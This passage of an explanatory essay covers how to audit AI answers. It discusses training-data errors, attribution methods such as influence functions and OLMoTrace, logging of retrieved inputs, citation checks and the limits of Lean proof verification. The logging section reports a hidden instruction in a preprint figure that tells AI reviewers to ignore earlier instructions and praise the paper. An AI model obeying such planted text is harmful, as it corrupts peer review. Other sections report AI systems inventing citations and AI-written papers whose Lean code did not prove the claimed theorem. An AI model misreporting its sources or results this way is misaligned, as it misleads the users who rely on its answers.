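How often an error appears also matters. When consistent errors outnumbered right solutions 60 to 40, the wrong solution won 72% of pairwise comparisons, and at 80 to 20 it won 90%. The pairwise test is fair because each problem has only one possible error. Consistent errors also went unfiltered in ordinary prose, when Krestnikov replaced every "France" in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo".

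These results come from a single-author preprint, and the models are tiny by commercial standards. The advantage over random errors appeared on both maths corpora only at 86 million parameters, and a 413-million-parameter model of an older design barely reproduced it, at 51.2%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models and has withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper. One was that models filter out errors more strongly when those errors take more information to describe. Two experiments that had seemed to support it actually measured the bias in pairwise scoring.

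If the pattern holds more widely, consistent errors do more harm than scattered ones. If a thousand clerks each mistype a different hospital's death count, training may partly average out the errors. But a hundred news stories that repeat *The Lancet*'s 18.0% death rate for hydroxychloroquine are all wrong in the same way, so averaging cannot correct them. An auditor who finds false statements should therefore check whether they agree with each other.

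### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also discount false text because of where it appears. A page's web address and style can be clues to its reliability, and a model could learn to give more weight to pages that look reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this can happen without anyone training for it directly. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, which here would mean learning which documents to learn from.

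This would weaken the link between false data and false answers, but only where the clues are good. Krestnikov cites a 2024 study which found that models trained on conflicting statements favor the more formal and polished ones. The hydroxychloroquine paper was formal, precise and published in a famous journal, so a model that had learned to rely on such features would probably have given it extra weight. If the developer's cleaning software removes web addresses and bylines, the model has few clues other than style.

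### False answers from accurate data

A model trained only on true data can still reach false conclusions for a statistical reason. Kalai and Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things are true, will state falsehoods at a predictable rate even if their training data contain no errors. The argument concerns "arbitrary" facts, which nobody can work out from other facts in the corpus.

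A person's birthday is an arbitrary fact. Suppose an error-free corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of these give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the corpus. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Many facts that appear only once are a sign that there are many more the corpus has missed. A standard estimate, called Good–Turing, puts the chance that the next such statement would give a new birthday at 2,000/10,000, or 20%.
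2. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays it hasn't seen.
3. The corpus contains no evidence about which unseen birthdays are right. For each person, one date is right and at least 364 are wrong.
4. Almost all of that 20% therefore goes to wrong dates.

The model would invent a birthday in roughly a fifth of such statements. Correcting the corpus wouldn't help, because it contains no errors.

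Kalai and Vempala point out limits to their argument. It gives no reason to expect mistakes about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or about systematic facts, such as sums. It also applies only to pretraining, and later training can reduce the errors. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports reducing them by deliberately making a model overconfident about facts it had learned well, which left less probability for invented ones. Calibration is usually desirable, so this is a trade-off, but it shows that the errors aren't inevitable.

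*Innovation* (2026) separates the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes invent facts from the conclusion that it does so at about the rate at which new facts would turn up. Both hold only up to an error term, which can grow with the size of the corpus. Once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of possible statements it leaves out, the guarantee gives no information unless further assumptions hold about how probable the various facts are.

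Accurate data don't guarantee accuracy on systematic facts either. Krestnikov trained some models on arithmetic problems with no false rule. The model with 86 million parameters gave 99.7% of the probability to the right solution when scored against 18 possible strings, but the one with 3.5 million gave it only 64.1%. The data were equally good in both cases, but the smaller model learned less from them.

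So even a flawless corpus isn't enough for premise 4. A model may answer well about a common drug and still invent a side effect for one that appears only once in the corpus.

### Text that causes an answer and text that supports it

Attribution to training examples can test whether a document caused an answer, meaning the model would have answered differently without it, or whether the document is evidence for the answer, meaning it states what the answer claims. An encyclopedia entry can support an answer but have hardly any effect on it, because the model had already learned the same fact from a thousand other pages. A page that mentions Detroit in passing can make the model more likely to answer "Detroit" to a question about car companies, without giving any reason to believe that answer.

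Premise 4 requires that the same text both support the answer and have caused it. If a supporting text had no effect on the model, its accuracy has nothing to do with the answer. A text's accuracy is also no reason to trust an answer that the text caused but doesn't support.

### Influence functions

The direct way to find out what a document caused is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. That would take one training run per document. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger and colleagues give the standard formula for the influence of a training document z on an answer q:

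influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) is a list with one number per weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the loss on z. If the gradients for z and q point the same way, training on z also made q more probable. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse gives more importance to weights that the rest of the training data barely constrain, because a single document can move those further.

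For example, a model might have only two weights, with gradients of (2, 1) for the document and (1, 3) for the answer, and curvature of 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. The influence is then (2 × 1)/4 + (1 × 3)/0.5, or 6.5, of which the second weight contributes 6. A positive result means that the model would have given the answer a lower probability if trained without the document, and a negative result means the opposite.

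For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. And because it estimates the effect of one document at a time, it can miss the effect of a group. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one may change nothing, although removing all 50 would change the answer.

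### Searching for matching text

A simpler approach is to look for the answer's words in the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer publishes all their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the system searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. It works as follows:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
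2. Keep the stretches with the lowest expected probability, which tend to be long or contain rare words.
3. Fetch up to 10 documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the whole prompt and answer, with more weight for rare words.

The developers sort every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, like an index, so the system can look up a phrase without reading through the whole corpus. In tests, it took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens, on a machine with no graphics processor. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, for example, the system found the same words in the training data, and users could follow a link to the original web page.

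Liu and colleagues warn that the documents the system finds shouldn't be read as causes of the answer or evidence for it. The system can also miss the real source when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The system did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it fell well behind a method designed for such changes, because each new name breaks the match.

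### Influential text often doesn't state the fact

Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds of attribution using their own influence method, TrackStar, on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data. For each of 5,415 facts, they retrieved the ten highest-ranked passages and checked whether any of them stated the fact. They also measured how much the probability of the right answer rose after further training on one of these passages.

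| Method | Facts for which at least one of the ten passages stated the fact | Average rise in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those already labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

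Many of the influential passages mentioned only one of the names involved. Others supported a guess at the answer, as when the top passage for a question about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema said that he was born in Amsterdam. Some had no visible connection to the question, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for where Cadillac was founded.

Accurate text can push a model towards a wrong answer. When asked what language "Présent" is in, one model answered English instead of French. One of the passages that most influenced this answer was a web page that repeatedly stated that an entry was available only in English and various other languages. The page may well have been correct, and an accuracy audit would have given no reason to remove it.

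Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with different methods. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact in their Wikipedia model, only 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. They first checked the method on facts that the model could no longer reproduce after they removed the relevant sentences, so those sentences could reasonably be expected to rank highly. Some of the gap was an artefact of their score scaling, which favours very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

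It isn't clear how much of the gap reflects what models learn from and how much reflects faults in the methods. The extra-training test measures what would change the finished model, so a passage may have little effect if the model already learned the fact from it early in training. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide the source of very common facts. They also found that influential passages stated the fact more often with larger models and later in training, so the gap may be smaller in today's best models.

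Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that faulty methods are at least part of the explanation. They trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. TRAK, a well-known method, found about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50 differently worded ones. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the form of the question reduced its success to almost nothing.

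Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods treat words that the model predicts confidently. The usual loss multiplies a word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the word's predicted probability. A word with a probability of 0.99 counts for a fiftieth as much as one with a probability of 0.5, even if it is the word that states the fact. Averaging over the whole document dilutes the signal further. Removing the multiplier and counting only the highest-scoring words improved the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The test favors keyword search, because each invented fact has distinctive words, and it covers fine-tuning rather than pretraining. But it suggests that some earlier results underestimated how much models learn from text that states the fact.

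### Cost and validation

Influence methods now run on very large models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied three of these methods to models with up to 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors, but each test covered only 512 passages of 512 tokens. At the speed reported for the slowest method on the largest model, 5.6 passages per second, processing a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 166 years, or two months on 4,000 processors if speed scaled perfectly with the number of processors. A large developer could afford that occasionally, but few others could.

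Storing compressed gradients reduces the compute needed to answer later questions, because the developer doesn't have to process the corpus again. TrackStar's store for 160 billion tokens took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, 15 trillion tokens would need about 8,200 terabytes.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than the compute required. To validate influence scores, researchers retrain a model many times on different parts of the data and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the method ranked the effects perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

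| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, replayed step by step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished weights, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The only method that came close to the truth must replay training, which limits it to fairly small runs. The methods that scale to a full corpus are much weaker, including TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues used. Their extra-training test does give separate evidence that the passages TrackStar retrieves affect the model.

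The dattri-LLM tests had better results on an easier task, removing one passage at a time from a training run of only 512 passages. The best correlation was 0.845 for GPT-2 and 0.633 for a model with 7 billion parameters. Nobody can check influence scores this way for a large model's full pretraining run, because even one extra run costs too much. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that correcting for random variation between runs makes such tests substantially cheaper, which should help with models of moderate size.

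Influence scores can still be useful when an auditor needs a group of important examples rather than an exact ranking. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned mostly on biosecurity texts. They removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and trained again. The loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

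### Auditing a single answer

Suppose a model trained in June 2020 tells a pharmacist, without looking anything up, that 18.0% of hospital patients on hydroxychloroquine died. An auditor with access to the training corpus could search it for the drug's name and the figure, and might find *The Lancet*'s paper and a hundred news stories. Reading them would show that the figure in all of them comes from Surgisphere's data. The auditor could then use influence scores to see whether these documents rank highly, and fine-tune a smaller model with and without them to see whether the answer changes.

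This would give the auditor a good reason to reject the answer, because every copy depends on data that nobody could verify. The influence scores would add only a little confidence that these documents were the cause, because a figure as specific as 18.0% is unlikely to have come from anywhere else.

A favourable result would be much weaker evidence. If the search found ten sound clinical trials that agreed with an answer, the auditor would have good evidence that the answer is true, but still wouldn't know whether the model had relied on those trials. The model might have guessed from the drug's name, and a similar guess might be wrong for the next drug. So the search can justify trust in this answer, but not in the model's other answers.

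A search that finds nothing is also informative. If the corpus doesn't contain a specific, arbitrary fact, such as a named patient's age, the model almost certainly made it up. Absence is weaker evidence of fabrication when the model could have inferred the fact from others. The search might also have missed a paraphrase or a translation.

All of this requires access to the training corpus. An outsider can use a search engine to look for evidence that an answer is true, but can't tell whether the model was trained on the pages that turn up. Influence methods also need the model's weights, and the most accurate ones need records from the training run. Quirke and colleagues point out that for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers publish only the finished weights, outsiders can use those methods only on their own fine-tuning.

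Any provider that holds its own training data could run a system like OLMoTrace without publishing all of it, by showing users only the matching passages. Users would have to trust that the provider has indexed the whole corpus.

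## Premises supplied at the time of use

Premise 5 covers everything a system receives along with the question: the documents a search component retrieves, the results tools return, and the assumptions a user types in. These inputs are much easier to audit than training data. If an answer draws on ten passages of 1,000 tokens each, one person reading 240 words a minute can read them all in about half an hour, whereas a full training corpus would take 390,000 working years. The provider can also save exactly what the model received, and each saved item is an input to one specific conclusion.

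### What to log

The provider has to make the record when the system answers, because web pages change and the same search may return different results a week later. A useful log for one answer would hold:

- the full prompt, including the developer's standing instructions
- each document's title, permanent identifier, version and retrieval time, with a hash of the file
- the passages that the system passed to the model, which may be two paragraphs of a 30-page paper
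- each tool's name and version, the request it received and the result it returned
- each stated assumption, who made it and on what evidence
- the model's version and settings, and the answer itself.

The evidence for an assumption is easy to leave out. A patient's weight of 70 kilograms might come from this morning's scales or from a guess, and the dose a system calculates from it will look the same either way.

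The log should also keep each document's text as the model received it, because a person may see something different on the page. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an instruction that Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in published research, found in a figure in a preprint. The instruction, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph, told any AI reviewer to ignore its earlier instructions and give the paper a good review. A reader would probably miss it on the page but could easily spot it in a log of the extracted text.

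### Four questions about a source

When an answer cites a source for a claim, an auditor can ask four questions in order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say what the answer claims it says?
3. Is it right?
4. Did the answer depend on it?

These questions form a chain, because a "no" to any of them means the source doesn't support the claim. The claim isn't necessarily false, since another source might support it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health advice, adds the question of whether a source is adequate for the user's situation. For example, a well-run trial in adults can be right and still be poor evidence about a child's dose.

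**Existence.** *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested commercial models and research agents, which search the web repeatedly before writing a long report. The models and agents fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

Checking a scholarly reference takes more care than testing a web address, which software can do. In May 2026, the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial with 31 references. According to Retraction Watch, at least nine of them cited articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written, so an auditor who checked only that the author and the journal exist would have accepted them.

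Invented references also turn up in the papers that AI systems retrieve. A group led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet*, which Retraction Watch summarizes. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a paper that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The group used AI to distinguish invented references from badly formatted ones, so it may have misclassified some. An assistant that quotes a real paper accurately can still pass on a claim supported only by an invented reference.

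**Support.** *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated system that writes medical questions, puts them to language models and scores how well the cited sources support the answers. Its verdicts matched the consensus of three US-licensed physicians 88% of the time. If it disagrees with physicians equally often elsewhere, the support rates it reports could be up to 12 percentage points too high or too low. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the main finding was that working links didn't ensure that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

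*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports the same problem in research agents. Their links often worked and led to relevant pages, which could hide factual failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites results from two benchmarks that give an idea of the scale. DRBench sets 100 PhD-level research tasks and checks whether each cited page supports the claim. Scores ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. DRACO takes 100 tasks from actual use of Perplexity, an AI search service, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Much of the gap between the two benchmarks probably comes from their different tasks and scoring, so neither gives a general rate.

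Neither benchmark checks whether the cited links exist. If an agent invented 13% of its links and 94% of the rest supported their claims, only 82% of its citations would support their claims.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested together whether cited sources exist and whether they support the answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. The full report gives 72% for Gemini and less than 25% for each of the others. If the four assistants answered equally many questions, the other three averaged about 17%.

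The journalists also found major accuracy issues, such as invented details and outdated information, in 20% of answers. That figure measures the accuracy of the answers, not of their sources, since an assistant can misreport an accurate news story or correctly repeat an inaccurate one. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. There are signs of progress. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares 51% in a BBC study from February 2025 with 37% in the later one. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's share of the answers, since the figure for all broadcasters was 45%.

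Testing whether a source is correct generally requires checking it against the facts, but a retraction is a clear warning that anyone can look up. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three openly available models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%. When a model did recognize a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason.

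The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Among 34,070 unretracted articles, Thelwall counted 28 false claims of retraction from titles and abstracts, and 55 from full texts. Even so, a warning from such a model is weak evidence when retractions are rare. If 100 of 100,000 papers had been retracted, the best model's detection rate and the lower rate of false claims would produce about 18 correct warnings and 82 false ones. Checking an up-to-date database of retractions avoids both kinds of mistake. The study did not measure how often models rely on retracted papers in their answers.

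**Dependence.** None of these evaluations tested whether an answer depended on the source it cites. A system could write an answer from what it learned in training and then search for a page to cite. Properly testing dependence on training data requires another training run, but testing dependence on a supplied document only requires another answer. The auditor can remove the document from the logged input, or change a figure in it, for example from 18.0% to 14.0%, and ask again. If the new answer gives 14.0%, it depended on the document. If it still gives 18.0%, the figure came from training or from another document in the log. The auditor should repeat the test several times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary between runs.

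### The Surgisphere paper again

On 25 May 2020, *The Lancet*'s paper on hydroxychloroquine would have passed all of these checks that software can run. The paper existed, it gave the death rates that an accurate answer would have attributed to it, and changing those rates in the input would have changed the answer.

A retraction lookup would not have caught the paper until 5 June, two weeks after it came out, and then only because other researchers had questioned its data. Such a lookup can only reveal problems that somebody has already exposed, so it is least useful when a paper is new and attracting the most attention.

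A log would have been useful even for answers from May. If it had recorded the paper's permanent identifier, on 5 June the provider could have searched its earlier answers, found the pharmacist's question and sent a correction.

### False assumptions in a question

A user's assumptions can be harder to spot than a document, because people often state them in passing. A pharmacist might ask, "Since hydroxychloroquine nearly doubles the death rate, what should we give instead?" An answer that only lists other drugs implies that the claim about hydroxychloroquine is true.

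How a system should respond to a premise depends on whether the user is assuming it or asserting it. If someone writes "suppose the patient weighs 70 kilograms", the system should work out the dose for 70 kilograms. If they state a false claim about a drug as fact, it should correct the claim before answering. The system can check a public claim against published evidence, but it cannot verify the patient's weight. It can only question an implausible figure, such as 700 kilograms, and repeat the assumption in its answer so that the user can notice a mistake.

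Thelwall's results suggest that models without a search tool would often miss a user's mistaken assumption that a retracted paper is still valid. Those models usually answered incorrectly when asked directly about retraction, and a request for only a summary gives them even less reason to consider it.

A capable model may also correct a false assumption without being asked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write "this argument" as a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof.

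One exchange can't show how often this happens. A repair of this kind can also mislead users. If they see only that the computer accepted the proof, they may conclude that their original argument was right.

### What Lean checks

The proof-checking software Lean nearly removes doubts about reasoning. Its kernel, a small part of the software, checks every step of a proof against basic logical axioms, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever or whatever wrote it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, in about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read. The organization that develops Lean ran the checker and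 declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. The security company Trail of Bits found one that let Lean accept a short, false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) states that the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and that Lean's developers have since fixed it. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several other languages. Checking a proof with more than one version helps, because independent programs are unlikely to share the same bug.

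The axioms are the premises of a Lean proof, and anyone can list them. Typing `#print axioms` and a theorem's name makes Lean show every axiom the proof uses, directly or through earlier results. Most ordinary mathematics needs at most three:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
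- `Quot.sound` allows a proof to treat equivalent objects as the same object.

If an author has added an axiom that says 2 + 2 = 5, it will appear in the list of axioms behind the proof. So will `sorryAx`, which means the author used the keyword `sorry` to skip part of the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, each of the ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 came with a Lean proof that a machine can re-check. Readers can therefore list the axioms behind those results themselves.

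The list doesn't include conditions written into the theorem itself. A theorem that begins "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true" may use only the standard axioms, but its conclusion still depends on the Riemann Hypothesis. A theorem's conditions can also be impossible to satisfy, which makes it true but useless. For example, every even prime above 10 is divisible by 7, because no such primes exist.

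Definitions can mislead a reader too. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a demonstration by the pseudonymous Sonny, presents seven tiny Lean files. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks. Three others relied on misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including one that used a separate kernel. Only someone who read the formal statement and its definitions could catch them.

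### Whether the formal statement matches the headline

Someone therefore has to confirm that the theorem the computer checked is the one in the announcement. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement but not a proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

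The work of checking a statement depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines of Lean to state, although Anthropic's proof runs to 13 million lines. It is much harder to check the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026, and the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena Project post says its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups, and calls the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because most mistakes in such definitions would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but a mistake could still produce a different theorem that is true.

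Authors can make this check easier by separating theorem statements from proofs. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) recommends putting only the statements in a separate folder and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to confirm that the proofs establish exactly those statements. A reviewer can then concentrate on a short file and any definitions it uses.

#### The manuscripts of October 2026

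On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They came from about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but was concerned about the proofs that no computer had checked.

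Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign, Retraction Watch reports, and revised 14 others. The sign error was in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction from it. Those two would have failed even if every step they added was valid, because they took a premise from the first. None of the three had a Lean version.

Some papers came with Lean code that didn't prove the headline result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, the Xena Project post estimates that about 38, or 13%, had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the result in the title, but readers could easily assume it did because the code was supplied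 with the paper.

A written proof may differ from its Lean version even when the final theorem is the same. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and it published a paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found several differences. In one, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean result needs m + 5. The Lean result is therefore weaker and doesn't confirm the paper's bound.

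This matters less for the theorem than for the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who needs only the final result can rely on the Lean proof once they have checked its statement. But a mathematician who uses the paper's bound would be relying on a step that Lean hasn't checked.

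Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than problems that computers provably can't solve in general. This limit on translating every text doesn't prevent an expert from checking one particular statement, and the comparison of the Navier–Stokes paper with its code shows that such a check can work.

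### Proofs about physical systems

A proof about the real world needs another kind of premise, a mathematical model of how that part of the world behaves. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance, although real water consists of molecules. A proof that a solution becomes infinite is therefore about the equations rather than real water, in which no measurement will ever be infinite.

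Consider an insulin pump whose software never gives a dose when a patient's blood glucose is below 6 units, and gives at most one dose before the next reading. The engineers assume that one dose lowers glucose by at most 2 units. They can then prove that the pump never takes the patient below 4:

6 − 2 = 4

The proof is valid, but in a patient who is more sensitive to insulin, a dose might lower glucose by 3 units, from 6 to 3. Checking the proof again wouldn't reveal this danger, so someone has to measure how patients respond.

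The same limit applies to fundamental physics. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, meaning that it has a firm mathematical basis. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the Lean code OpenAI's advisers later released establishes only a weak form of existence, which alone does not satisfy the official statement of the prize problem. The post also doubts OpenAI's broader claim about "completions of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles, and suggests that the result may concern a theory called SU(5), which disagrees with experiment. If so, the theory would describe nature incorrectly even if the mathematics were flawless. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory before there was such a proof because its predictions match their measurements.

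Supporters of proofs about physical systems reasonably reply that no one can say anything useful about a machine without some model of the world. An engineer who relies on tests and experience also uses one, usually without writing it down. A formal proof states its assumptions, so other people can challenge them. For the pump, the proof reduces a question about thousands of lines of software to a question about how far one dose lowers glucose, which doctors can measure.

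Engineers can also choose a more cautious assumption. If one dose might lower glucose by 3 units, the pump can wait to give a dose until the reading reaches 7. The proof then guarantees a minimum of 4 again, but everyone's glucose runs higher. The pump can also check the assumption during use, and stop and sound an alarm if glucose falls faster than assumed.

The reply works best for assumptions that someone thought to write down. If the engineers' model leaves out exercise, or a sensor that has slipped and reads 2 units too high, the proof won't reveal the omission. A cautious limit on the effect of insulin wouldn't protect the patient from a faulty reading, and an alarm that relies on the same sensor might not sound.
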